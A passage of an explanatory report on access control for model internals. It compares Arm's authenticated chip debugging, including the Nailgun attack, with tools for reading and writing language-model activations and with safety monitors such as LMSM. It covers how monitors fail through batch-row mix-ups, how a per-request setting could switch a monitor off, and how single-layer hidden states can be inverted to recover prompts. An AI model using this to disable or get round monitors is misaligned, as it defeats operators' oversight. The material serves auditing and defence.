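It applies this to each permission bit separately. "Allowed" is 1 only if every certificate in the chain has a 1 in that position. "Adjustable" marks the permissions the manufacturer left open to debug requests, and "fixed" gives the permanent values of the rest. Arm lets the chip maker decide what the 128 bits mean, so the four below are invented.

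| | Alter secure | Observe secure | Alter non-secure | Observe non-secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Root certificate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repair certificate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjustable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Granted** | **0** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

Her request succeeds, but without access to the secure software. The chip drops any excess permissions from a request, whereas it would reject a certificate for the wrong chip. It can report the permissions it granted, but Arm makes that report optional, so she may not learn that she lacks secure access until she tries to read secure memory and fails.

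Her firm can't solve the problem by issuing itself a certificate that grants more permissions. The chip combines all the certificates with AND, so a 0 in any of them stays a 0. But the manufacturer can make a serious mistake in the last part of the formula. If it had set the fixed value of "alter secure" to 1, everyone who unlocked one of these terminals, including her, would have received that permission without asking for it.

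ADAC can also limit access by naming software partitions, but these rules are looser. If no certificate in the chain names a partition, the holder may request any of them, a default that anyone copying the scheme should notice. If some do, the chip can grant access to partitions named anywhere in the chain. Read literally, this rule lets a lower certificate add a partition that the one above it left out, which the AND rule prevents for permission bits. A chip maker can impose further limits.

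### How a real device applies the result

Granting debug access while secrets are in memory is risky. *ADAC (Authenticated Debug Access Control)*, from the documentation of the open-source firmware project Trusted Firmware-M, therefore requires a device in the secured stage to restart when someone asks to debug it.

Trusted Firmware-M's *ADAC implementation for RSE platform* describes one such system, for a security subsystem in Arm's confidential-computing design. The software first checks the device's life-cycle stage. In the secured stage, it allows no debugging of the protected components, whatever certificate the engineer holds. At other stages, it authenticates the request, stores the result and restarts the device. Early in the restart, the boot software applies the permissions and locks the controls so they can't be changed during the session. Ending the session requires another restart.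 While debugging is on, the device's attestation (its signed statement about its own configuration) must differ from the usual one.

Ideally, the same boot code would authenticate the engineer and apply the permissions in one step, leaving no chance to tamper in between. But the first boot code on this platform has little memory and can't be changed after manufacture, so a flaw in its authentication would last for the life of the device. The developers therefore put authentication in software they can update, and the boot stage only applies the permissions.

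### A route the permissions missed

ADAC determines which debug signals should be on. Arm states that the specification does not cover how chips enforce those signals, and Ning and Zhang showed in 2019 that this enforcement can go seriously wrong.

The four signals control debugging based on the processor being debugged and whether it is in a secure state, regardless of the privileges of whoever is debugging it. That did little harm while the debugger was a separate machine connected by a cable, since its user needed physical access anyway. Since the ARMv7 generation, however, one processor has been able to debug another on the same chip without a cable. Arm kept the old signals for this new route. If they were on, software with only ordinary operating system privileges could use one processor to take control of another that was running secure software.

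Ning and Zhang called this attack Nailgun. The features worked as designed, so the attack didn't need a software bug. The researchers used it to obtain a fingerprint image from one phone's secure memory. Restrictions on the observation features had a similar gap, because they covered one way of reaching the relevant registers but left another open.

The attack would have mattered less if manufacturers had kept the signals off. Ning and Zhang examined development boards, internet-connected gadgets, cloud servers and phones, and found the signals wholly or partly on. Almost all the platforms were vulnerable. Arm designed the signals, chip makers decided how to control them, and device makers chose the settings, so responsibility was divided. One chip let only secure software change the signals, so the operating system could not turn on debugging even for its own non-secure programs. Another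 let an external debugger turn on the signals meant to restrict it.

The researchers notified Arm, along with device makers and cloud companies including Samsung, Huawei and Scaleway. According to the researchers, chip makers said they were working with them on a solution, and MediaTek said it planned to use hardware to restrict access to the debug registers. The US government's National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2018-18068 Detail*, lists the problem for one Raspberry Pi model "and possibly other devices". A later paper, *Revisiting ARM Debugging Features*, presents a defence that uses Arm's virtualisation features and reports a negligible loss of speed.

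Arm has also changed its architecture. Henderson (2022), in *target/arm*, a note on a change to the QEMU processor emulator, describes Debugv8p4 as concerning secure and non-secure access to the debug registers. Nailgun exploited a weakness in the same area, but Henderson does not connect the two, and Arm may have had other reasons for the change.

Stronger authentication alone would not close this kind of gap. If a chip with the Nailgun weakness used ADAC perfectly, the attack would fail while the chip was locked, because the signals would be off. But once an engineer with a valid certificate unlocked secure debugging, other software on the chip might be able to use the same permission until the session ended. A sound permission has to specify who is debugging as well as what they may debug, and the hardware has to check both on every route.

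### Programs that can only watch

Another way to prevent interference is to give the observer no connection that could carry a change. *IPU* (McDougall, Wadle and colleagues, 2023) presents a design for a hardware introspection unit, a very small processor that sits beside one part of a chip and receives signals from it but can't send any back. An ordinary debug port, by contrast, needs a permission check to keep an observer from altering anything.

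The chip's designers choose up to 32 signals for the unit to observe when they lay out the chip. The unit processes these signals with small programs, and people can write new ones after the chip is manufactured. One program might sort every output of a matrix multiplier, the type of circuit that does most of the computation in AI chips, into a histogram. It could send out the histogram once every million cycles and never release the individual values. McDougall and colleagues also used 17 signals to find which instructions were wasting a processor's time. In simulations and a prototype circuit design, the unit took up less than 1% of the chip's area and used under 25 milliwatts.

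The unit runs only programs with a valid signature, so the decision to sign one is also the decision to grant access. McDougall and colleagues suggest that a chip company could adopt one of these policies:

- **Closed:** outsiders may not run their own programs.
- **Restrictive:** outsiders may submit programs, and the company reviews the source code before signing.
- **Permissive:** developers with recognised credentials may run programs.

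The restrictive policy resembles an arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, in which an auditor develops tests on a mock model and submits them for someone to run on the real one. In both cases, the owner can inspect exactly what the outsider will compute. A debug certificate doesn't allow this, because it specifies which parts of the chip an engineer may reach without limiting what she does there.

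Reviewers still have to judge what a program's output reveals. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that observations could expose details of the chip's design or let someone make guesses about neighbouring parts that the unit doesn't monitor. They consider the risk comparable to that of existing performance counters and leave formal guarantees to future work.

The unit also drops any data that arrives while it is busy, because it must never slow down the part it watches. A larger buffer would only postpone the loss. Programs therefore have to sample or summarise, which works well for finding bottlenecks but poorly for catching one rare event.

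A more awkward problem for audits is that McDougall and colleagues would disable the units in deployments where the parties don't trust each other, which includes an audit by a sceptical outsider. Disabling them would follow industry practice for other monitoring features.

### What these designs take for granted

Permissions of this kind depend on conditions that processors meet better than neural networks do. The most basic is that everything worth protecting has a known location. A breakpoint requires an address, a certificate may need the identifier of a software partition, and whoever writes an introspection program needs to know what each of its 32 signals means. The engineer looking for a corrupted counter can set her watchpoint only because she can look up where the program stores the counter. A rule against reading an area of memory protects a key only while the key, and anything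 that would reveal it, stays in that area.

Debugging by halting also depends on the processor's registers and memory staying unchanged while it is stopped. This lets an engineer read a thousand values one after another, treat them as a snapshot of a single moment, and then resume the program where it left off. But the world outside the chip keeps running, and the processor leaves interrupts unanswered until it resumes. Tools that observe the processor without halting it, such as the introspection units, avoid this disturbance but lose data if they can't keep up.

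Finally, a permission can't refer to a boundary between protected and unprotected parts until someone has drawn it. TrustZone provides the boundary, but the people who build a device decide what goes on each side. The technician's certificate keeps her out of the terminal's secure memory, but if a programmer had carelessly left a copy of the payment keys in ordinary memory, the technician could read them with the permissions she already has.

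## Controlling reads and writes in the software that serves a model

Researchers usually examine a language model by inserting their own code into its program at chosen points, called hooks. Each time the computation reaches a hook, the code there receives an activation, which it can save, replace or leave unchanged. A researcher with a small model can do this on her own machine without anyone's permission. If the model is too big for her machine, or its holder won't give her a copy, she has to send her code to the model, and the holder has to decide what code to accept.

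### Sending an experiment to the model

Anthropic built a tool called Garçon for its own researchers because its largest models no longer fitted on a single computer. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it, a researcher starts a server with the model loaded and connects to it from a notebook. The server has named probe points, such as "layers.4.mlp.post_activation", which lies inside the feed-forward network of layer 4. The researcher writes a short function and attaches it to a probe point. On the next run, the server passes the function the array of numbers the model has computed there. The model then continues with the array the function returns, or with the original if the function returns nothing.

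The function can also run on the server and return only a summary. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know which tokens activate each neuron most strongly, across potentially millions of examples. Their function keeps a running list of the top ten for each neuron and discards the rest, because returning every activation would be orders of magnitude slower. This method is also useful for access control, because a holder could release the top ten and withhold the full set of activations.

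Garçon itself restricts very little. Elhage and colleagues describe no login, no permissions for particular probe points and no log of who read what. The functions may contain any Python code, and the server sends the model's weights on request. This makes sense among colleagues who can already download the weights from company storage. Arbitrary code from an outsider would be a serious risk, because it could copy the weights or tamper with someone else's experiment.

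Accepting a description of the experiment is safer than accepting a program. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents two tools that work this way. NNsight is a Python library that runs on the researcher's machine. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs large open-weight models (those with published weights) for researchers, with funding from the US National Science Foundation.

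In one NNsight example, a researcher sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the", which makes it predict a word such as "lie". She writes this as ordinary-looking Python. NNsight records the operations as an intervention graph, a list of steps and the connections between them, instead of running the code immediately. It then sends the graph as text to NDIF, which already has the model loaded. NDIF runs the researcher's steps between the model's own and returns only the values she marked for saving.

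Her graph connects to the model through getters, which take values out of the model's computation, and setters, which put values back in. The neuron experiment needs a setter at layer 16 and a getter at the output. Because the graph is data, the host can inspect it before running anything. The graph also consists of basic mathematical operations, which leave much less room for malicious code than a Python program does, though running outside requests still adds some risk.

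NDIF requires researchers to register for a key, and each model's provider decides who may use that model. NNsight enforces the provider's decision indirectly, because it has to download an outline of the model from Hugging Face, where the provider controls access, before it can send a request. This check happens before the request reaches NDIF, so NDIF would need its own check to stop a request written by hand. Each graph changes only its own run, and users work with a copy of the weights, so they can't damage the shared model. The copy contains the same numbers as the original, so it doesn't keep the weights secret, which is harmless only because they are already public.

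Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues don't describe an access log or a read-only permission. The host could easily add a read-only permission by refusing any graph that contains a setter.

They also say that Garçon is unsafe to share because it runs arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate running copy of the model. Elhage and colleagues say that several users can share one server, and Garçon keeps their saved values apart. Both accounts can be right, because colleagues can share a server that would be unsafe to share among strangers.

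A company with secret weights would want tighter limits than NDIF's. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes capping how much data can leave the service. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If all users together could download 10 gigabytes a day (an invented figure), copying the model would take the entire allowance for 200 days, and a watchful host should notice. Researchers could work within such a cap because they can summarise their results on the server. The paper presents audits as a future use of the same standards, and NDIF's initial task is to serve open models.

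### Finding a value in a busy server

NDIF and Garçon are research tools, so they don't need to be very fast. A company with many customers runs its model on a serving engine such as vLLM, and the optimisations that make the engine fast also make it hard to locate a particular value.

Even the names of locations are unreliable. A program reaches the layers of GPT-2 through "model.transformer.h" and those of Llama through "model.model.layers" (Dumas, 2025). An update to Hugging Face's widely used model library also changed the form in which Llama and Qwen layers return their results, which broke many experiments without any error message. Dumas's library, *nnterp*, gives the same names to locations in more than 50 model variants and runs tests when it loads a model, including a check that attention proportions add up to one. A permission that names a location should therefore also specify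 the software version.

Batching causes a more serious problem. A serving engine processes many users' requests together, stacking their tokens into one array with a row for each token. As requests finish, others take their place. Suppose row 7 holds Ana's latest token. Her answer ends, and at the next step row 7 holds Ben's. A program with permission to examine Ana's request will now read Ben's hidden state unless something keeps track of the change.

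If a prompt begins with text that the engine has recently processed, the engine can reuse the stored keys and values and skip the computation for that part. It then produces no hidden states for that part, so there are none to read.

Compiled execution also makes activations harder to read. Normally the main processor launches each operation on the graphics processor (GPU) separately, which wastes time. Serving engines avoid this by recording the model's whole sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replaying it. Every replay uses the same array shapes and memory addresses. It doesn't run the model's Python code, so ordinary Python hooks don't fire during replay. Anyone who wants to read an activation must either turn off the recording or include the copying step in it.

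The address is fixed, as it is for a watchpoint on a chip, but because the server batches requests, the data there may belong to a different customer at each step.

Turning off the recording slows generation considerably. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) found that steering a single layer with NNsight added 154% to the average time between tokens, and that TransformerLens, another research library, added 443%. The post that introduced *vLLM-Lens*, a tool for capturing activations in vLLM, reports that the tool ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM and 10.6 times faster than NNsight's vLLM version at the time. Its developers ran that benchmark on the machines they had tuned it for, and they note that a newer version of NNsight roughly closes the gap.

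Attention scores are harder to get than hidden states. In a 16,000-token conversation, a full table of attention scores has 256 million entries for every head in every layer. Serving engines therefore use FlashAttention, a fused kernel (a single GPU program that does the work of several). It calculates the scores in small blocks in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, uses each block to update the output, and discards it. The result is exact, but the scores never reach main memory, so even an auditor with permission to read them would find none there.

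The largest models also run on several GPUs. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, explain that this splits the hidden states between devices, which discard them as generation proceeds. Their system collects the states during the normal run. For 1,500 tokens in a model with 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, one type of activation takes about 1.97 gigabytes. Saving every activation in case an auditor wants it later would quickly become impractical for a busy service.

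### Installing programs that read and write

ORIGAMI is a system built into vLLM that deals with most of these obstacles. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 interpretability methods and found that they could describe how each one interacts with a model by specifying four things:

- **Operation:** a read, a write, or a conditional write, which changes a value only if some test succeeds.
- **Condition:** what triggers the method, such as a certain token or activation.
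- **Location within a layer:** one of eight hook locations, for example just after the feed-forward network.
- **Layers:** one, several or all of them.

One of the surveyed methods makes a model refuse requests about an unwanted topic. It reads the hidden state at layer 12 and measures its similarity to a vector that represents the topic. If the similarity passes a threshold, the method adds a "refusal" vector at layers 15 to 23. A developer can specify all of this in eight short lines, and a written permission would need to contain nearly the same information.

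Before the server starts, ORIGAMI translates such descriptions into GPU operations and inserts them into the recorded sequence. It rejects a program that specifies a location the model doesn't expose, or that tests a condition at the same layer it changes or a later one.

Customers' requests need different programs, even when they are in the same batch. ORIGAMI keeps a table with one bit for each combination of request and program, and updates it at every step as the batch changes. Each program acts only on the rows where its bit is 1. Only the contents of the table change, so the recorded operations stay the same. An operator can also switch a program off for everyone within microseconds. Without ORIGAMI, that would require a restart, which takes 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the server can't answer any requests during that time.

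These bits select programs but don't authorise anyone. A request's configuration can exclude an otherwise active program, which is convenient for optional steering. If customers could set that configuration, they could turn off a safety monitor for their own requests, so an operator would have to prevent them from changing it.

To recover attention scores, Blum and colleagues wrote a modified version of FlashAttention called FlashInspect. It relies on the fact that most methods need only the large scores. In the softmax step, the share of attention that goes to token c is:

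p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(k))

Here s(c) is the token's raw score, and the sum runs over all the tokens in view. FlashAttention processes those tokens in blocks, so the full sum is available only at the end. The running sum only grows, so a token's share of it can only fall. FlashInspect can therefore safely drop any token whose share is already below the chosen threshold.

In an example with a threshold of 0.25, four tokens are split into two blocks, with exp(s) equal to 6 and 2 in the first block and 8 and 4 in the second. After the first block, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so FlashInspect keeps both tokens. The second block brings the sum to 20, and FlashInspect keeps the third token, which has a share of 0.4, but drops the fourth, which has 0.2. A final pass recalculates the remaining shares as 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and removes the second token because its share is now below the threshold.

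The shares add up to one, so with a threshold of 0.1, no more than ten tokens can pass. The 256 million entries in the earlier example shrink to at most 160,000. FlashInspect needs extra space for tokens it keeps temporarily and marks its output as incomplete if that space runs out, which never happened in the tests. On long conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced throughput (the number of tokens processed per second) by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for calculating the scores a second time. An auditor who gets attention scores this way sees nothing below the threshold, so whoever sets it partly decides what she can find.

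Reading and writing hidden states usually slows serving only slightly. Blum and colleagues ran nine programs, one at a time, on models of up to 123 billion parameters and report that throughput fell by 1.84% on average. With six programs running together on Llama 3.1 8B, throughput was 9.7% lower than in plain vLLM, and it recovered completely once all six were off. Sparse autoencoders slow serving much more because they are large networks themselves. Running them on five layers cut throughput by up to 29.9%. They also take memory from the key-value cache, which leaves room for fewer simultaneous users, so ORIGAMI returns that memory to the cache when the autoencoders are inactive.

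ORIGAMI is still a prototype. Its greatest weakness, and the one that matters most for outside access, is that it doesn't fully restrict what programs can do. Each program gets its own working memory, but nothing strictly prevents one program from accessing another's memory. Developers may also supply custom GPU code, which ORIGAMI doesn't verify for safe operation, so the label "read" on such a program shows only what its developer intends. Blum and colleagues say that production systems would need both strict memory isolation and verification of custom code.

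### Keeping a reading with its request

Language Model Security Modules, or LMSM, takes its name and design from Linux Security Modules, a framework in the Linux kernel. When a program tries to open a file, for example, the kernel passes the details to a security module, which allows or denies the operation, and the kernel enforces the decision. People can replace the module without rebuilding the kernel.

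Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, apply this division to safety monitors that read activations. In their running example, an operator wants to refuse working instructions for breaking into computers. The operator installs a detector, which might be a probe, along with a policy that says when to check the detector's score and what to do if the score is too high. LMSM then has three duties, whichever detector it runs:

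- **Request association:** keep each score with the request that produced it.
- **Execution of the declared policy:** make sure the promised checks take place.
- **Authorised release:** send out a response only as the results of those checks allow.

Several other tools, including vLLM-Lens, already label captured activations by request. According to Zhang and colleagues, these tools leave the other duties to whoever writes the analysis code.

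LMSM stores everything under a request's identifier, rather than its row in the batch, to keep scores with their requests. It creates an empty file when a request arrives and deletes the file when the request ends.

Checking that the detector ran is harder, because an engine optimisation can skip it silently. LMSM places a copy operation inside the recorded GPU operations. Each time this operation copies the activations, it also saves the current generation step's number. Before the engine chooses the next token, LMSM compares the saved number with the expected one. If they differ, the activations are left over from earlier, and LMSM marks the affected requests as failed. LMSM also won't start the server in an unsupported configuration.

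A request ends with one of three outcomes: every promised check ran, a check failed to run, or the response ended before a check was due. The release gate holds the whole response until the outcome is known. If a check failed to run, the user always receives a standard refusal. If the response ended before a check was due, the operator's policy determines whether the response is released. This can happen under one of the policies in the study, which checks only once, after 64 tokens. Another policy checks after every token.

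Zhang and colleagues tested the server without the filing system by storing the same detector's results by batch row and not clearing them when a new request arrived. With the policy that checks every token, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed. The server released 878 responses to harmful HarmBench prompts that it would otherwise have refused. This happened because the server applied one request's results to another, even though nobody had attacked it or weakened the detector. The policy with a single check fared better because it detected that its observations were missing and refused the affected requests.

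The complete system made no such mistakes in 37,488 request executions. If an auditor's software had the same bug and confused rows, she might report one user's hidden states as another's, and the numbers would look normal.

With vLLM's default optimisations on, LMSM kept at least 96.4% of native throughput for every detector. A version of the single-check policy that used a Python hook kept only 35–49%. LMSM is faster partly because it calculates only what the policy needs. One detector, a released tool similar to a sparse autoencoder, has 163,840 features, of which the policy reads 15. Reading those 15 features is also much narrower access than reading a whole layer.

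The single-check policy reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 39.4% to 3.3%, but raised refusals of harmless requests in another test set from 0.8% to 3.1%. Zhang and colleagues treat the detector's quality separately from the duties, since LMSM can apply a poor detector flawlessly.

LMSM's current version doesn't support models split across several GPUs, which rules out the largest ones. It also assumes the operator is completely trustworthy, so while it protects the service from its users, it doesn't help an auditor who needs protection from the service.

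### What an auditor's gate would still need

The table compares these four systems with Arm's authenticated debugging. The parallels with debug ports don't come from the papers on these systems, although Zhang and colleagues make a comparison with the Linux kernel.

| System | Who is authenticated | What they may do | Are reading and writing separate? | What is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's debug design | An engineer with a signed certificate | Whatever every certificate in the chain allows | In older chips; only partly in newer ones | Optionally, the permissions granted |
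| Garçon | Nobody, as described | Run any Python code and read the weights | No | Values the researcher saves |
| NNsight and NDIF | Registered users with the provider's approval for the model | Run any valid intervention graph | In the graph, but not as permissions | Results the researcher saves |
| ORIGAMI | Nobody, as described | Run programs that the operator has installed | Developers declare them separately, but custom code is unverified | The programs' outputs |
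| LMSM | Nobody, as described; it trusts the operator | Read declared activations and block responses | Policies can't alter activations | Whether each check ran, and why a response was blocked |

None of the four software systems checks a credential that specifies which internal states an individual auditor may read or change. NDIF comes closest, but its approval covers a whole model. LMSM's policies can only observe and block, but this limit applies to the operator's monitors, not to a person. A model holder who wants to give an auditor read access to layer 20 and nothing else would have to build that check.

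That check would also have to cover every route, as Nailgun showed on chips. vLLM's security documentation warns that its API key protects only some of the server's web addresses and that many sensitive ones require no authentication.

An access log is also missing. LMSM keeps the most detailed records of the four. They would show that a monitor ran on a particular request and which rule blocked the response, but they are not designed to show that an employee copied hidden states for an hour.

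The auditor is in an even worse position, because in all four systems she must take the holder's word that the model she is examining is the one the company sells and that the returned values came from her experiment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the release gate and its records could run in trusted hardware, but they leave this to future work.

Many of the parts needed on the holder's side already exist, but no published system appears to combine them. A host could accept an intervention graph, check it against a signed certificate like Arm's, reject any setter or layer the certificate doesn't cover, and use LMSM's method to keep the results with the right request.

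An auditor revises her experiments constantly, but ORIGAMI has to build in its programs before the server starts, so each new experiment would require a restart that interrupts the service. It would make more sense to give her a separate copy of the model on the holder's machines, where slow but flexible tools like NNsight are good enough, and to install only finished, reviewed programs on the system that customers use.

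## Why permissions by address fit neural networks badly

Suppose a model holder builds the missing check, and an auditor's certificate lets her read the hidden states at layer 20 and nothing else. The gate can enforce that rule exactly, but the holder still won't know what she can learn from layer 20, because the rule specifies which numbers she may read but not what information they encode.

On a chip, an address gives the location of a stored value, and a program keeps known content, such as a payment key, at a particular address. A rule that controls access to that address therefore controls access to the key.

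Each number in a neural network's hidden state has an exact coordinate, such as layer 20, token 7, entry 312, but the coordinate doesn't identify what the number represents. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve predictions, and nobody assigns "the user is a doctor" or "this conversation is a test" to a place of its own. A permission to see one of those and not the other needs an address for each piece of information, and no table lists these addresses.

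### Features that overlap

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, explains that a model usually spreads a concept over many activations, and that a single neuron may take part in several apparently unrelated computations. Permission to read entry 312 of the hidden state would therefore give the auditor only partial information about each of many concepts. If every concept had a direction at right angles to all the others, the holder could avoid this problem by releasing the hidden state's component along one direction, which would contain no information about the other concepts.

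Superposition rules that out. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as an equation for a hidden state h with n entries:

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Each f is the direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's strength. Strengths are never negative, and most are zero at any moment. The number of features, m, is much larger than n. Only n directions can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions, so some features must overlap.

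The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. To read the second feature, the gate takes the dot product of h with f₂. The dot product of f₂ with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is cos 120° = −½. The reader therefore receives

f₂ · h = a₂ − (a₁ + a₃)/2

The reading is 1 if only the second feature is on, with strength 1, but also if the first and second are both on, each with strength 2. If only the first is on, with strength 1, the reading is −½. Since strengths are never negative, the reader then knows that the first or third feature is active, though she had permission for neither.

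Forbidding the second direction works no better. The three directions add up to zero, so a reader with permission for the first and third can add her two readings, flip the sign, and get exactly the reading the holder withheld.

A gate that reads all of h can do better. If at most two features are on at once, only one set of strengths fits a given hidden state, so the gate can compute all three strengths and release only a₂. If all three features can be on, even this gate can't isolate a₂, because adding the same amount to every strength leaves h unchanged. For example, h is the same when all three features are equally strong as when all three are off.

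In a real model, most pairs of features probably overlap far less, but there are many more features. Korznikov and colleagues built an artificial data set with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features on at a time. The dot product of two such directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.1, so 19 unrelated features would together add an error of roughly 0.4 to a reading whose true value is about 1.

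Even the axes of the hidden state are largely arbitrary. The model's holder can apply any rotation to everything the layers write into the residual stream and undo it in every matrix that reads from the stream. After a small adjustment to the normalisation steps, the model gives the same answers as before, although nearly every entry of every hidden state has changed. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) discusses related symmetries, such as reordering neurons or attention heads. The axes are less arbitrary for neurons inside the feed-forward network, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. But if a permission covers "entries 1 to 100 at layer 20", the model's holder could change what those entries contain in the next release without any customer noticing, and an auditor's saved probes would stop working.

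### What a single layer gives away

Since entries make poor boundaries, a holder might grant access by whole layers instead. But recent work on whether hidden states determine the input text suggests that an auditor with only layer 20 can see almost as much as one with all 80 layers.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never give the same hidden state at the last token. ("Injective" means that no two inputs share an output.) The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between these hidden states as a function of the model's weights. For the smooth functions that make up a typical transformer, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights of measure zero. Constructing weights that separate the two prompts rules out the first case. Random initial weights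 then fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent can't move them into it in any finite number of steps.

The states of all the tokens at any one earlier layer determine the last token's final state. If two prompts had identical states throughout layer 20, their final states would be identical too. Each layer's full set of states therefore determines the text as surely as the last token's final state does.

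Nikolaou and colleagues also recover the text in practice. Their algorithm, SipIt, needs the hidden states of every token at one layer. The first token's state depends only on that token, so SipIt tries candidates until one reproduces the observed state. It then does the same for each later token, keeping the earlier ones fixed. For GPT-2, whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, while guessing the whole prompt at once would be infeasible. Using gradients to choose good candidates, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly in an average of 28 seconds each. Guessing each token at random also worked but took over an hour. The choice of layer only slightly affected the running time.

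The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a finite set of prompts. Von Strauss points out that this kind of proof does not cover hard clipping of gradients or low-precision training updates, both of which are common, so for commercial models the tests are stronger evidence than the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in about 5 billion comparisons between prompts, and none when they compressed the weights to 4 bits. Von Strauss compressed the activations instead and found no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest prompts to tell apart also came closer together as they grew longer.

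A counting argument gives another limit. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens outnumber the possible hidden states, so some of them must share a last-token state, though the prompts that collide may all be gibberish. More importantly, having only the last token's state makes recovery much harder. Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes between the existence of a single correct answer, which injectivity guarantees, and the difficulty of computing it.

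Running SipIt also requires computing hidden states for candidate prompts. An auditor with a copy of the weights can do this. An auditor with mediated access can too, but more slowly, if that access returns layer 20 for any prompt she submits. She learns nothing by recovering prompts she chose herself, but when the hidden states come from customers' traffic, permission to see only layer 20 may in effect let her read the conversations.

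Adding noise doesn't easily fix the rule. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested 1,536 noise settings on single hidden states against an attacker who had to pick the right text from a list. None kept the state both moderately useful and moderately private. One design cut a simple attacker's success rate on Mistral 7B from above 90% to 7%, but an attacker who accounted for the shape of the noise succeeded every time.

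Limiting access by layer is still somewhat useful. The choice of layer affects how easily a probe can extract information, as the lie-detection audits showed, and an auditor without the weights can't recompute the layers she wasn't given. Token positions are a firmer boundary in one direction. A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so access to the first 50 positions reveals nothing about a user's choice of the 51st word beyond what the first 50 already suggest. But access to the 51st position may reveal everything before it.

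### Autoencoder features as names

If layers and entries are the wrong units, the holder could write permissions for features instead. It would train a sparse autoencoder, publish a numbered list of what each feature seems to track, and let the auditor read only, for example, feature 4,812, "Python code". The gate would run the autoencoder on the whole hidden state and release only that feature's activation, a single number. One of LMSM's policies already works much like this. This is the best answer to the problem of addresses, but its success depends on whether the features make reliable names.

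Autoencoders leave part of each activation unexplained. In the main tests by Korznikov and colleagues on real models, fully trained autoencoders had an explained variance of about 0.85, meaning that their reconstructions reproduced about 85% of the variation in the activations. The other 15% is not assigned to any feature. This does little harm if the auditor may read only listed features, since the gate never releases the remainder. A rule that lets her read everything except certain features is much weaker, because the remainder may contain traces of the forbidden ones.

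A good score doesn't show that the names are right, either. Korznikov and colleagues tested the autoencoders on the artificial data set, whose 3,200 features were known. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs reached an explained variance of 0.71. Three designs found only 7–9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, found 43%. They found the common features but missed most of the rare ones, so an auditor relying on them could miss a trigger that almost never appears.

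On real models, where nobody knows the true features, the researchers fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or kept them close to their random starting point. These restricted versions did nearly as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a description predicts when a feature activates, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. Calling them all random slightly overstates the restriction, because in one version each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. Still, a plausible label and a high score are clearly not enough to certify a feature for use in a contract.

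Names also change with the size of the dictionary. A small autoencoder may have one feature for code, where a larger one has separate features for Python, error messages and comments. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask and others, cited in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), found that features vary with dictionary size and concluded that they are not canonical units. Korznikov and colleagues mention a related fault, feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific one covers instead. If the holder blocked "code" but "Python" had absorbed some of its cases, an auditor with access to "Python" would see cases that the block was meant to hide.

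Training the same autoencoder twice can also produce different names. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), two runs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting values shared 30% of their 131,000 features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

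Gerasimov and colleagues report more encouraging results. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The stable features carried most of the information useful for reconstructing activations and predicting text, while the unstable ones mostly tracked punctuation, word fragments and the like. The unstable features still weren't pure noise, because together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, though along different axes each time.

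GPT-2 is much smaller than Llama 3 8B, and its autoencoders had an eighth as many features, which may explain part of the gap between 75% and 30%. Gerasimov and colleagues also count two features as the same if their directions have a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows them to be about 45 degrees apart. That is a close resemblance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but it is a loose match for a permission, because two features at that limit would share only about half their variance.

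A holder can avoid most of the instability by training one dictionary, freezing it and naming its version in the certificate. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from features that had reappeared across many runs, with almost no loss in explained variance. The instability would return whenever the holder changed the model or an outside party retrained the autoencoder to check the labels. With a frozen dictionary, it is sensible to let the auditor read a few well-tested features, because this limits how much the auditor receives and the parties can measure in advance how each feature behaves. A list of forbidden features gives no comparable protection.

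### Removing a forbidden concept

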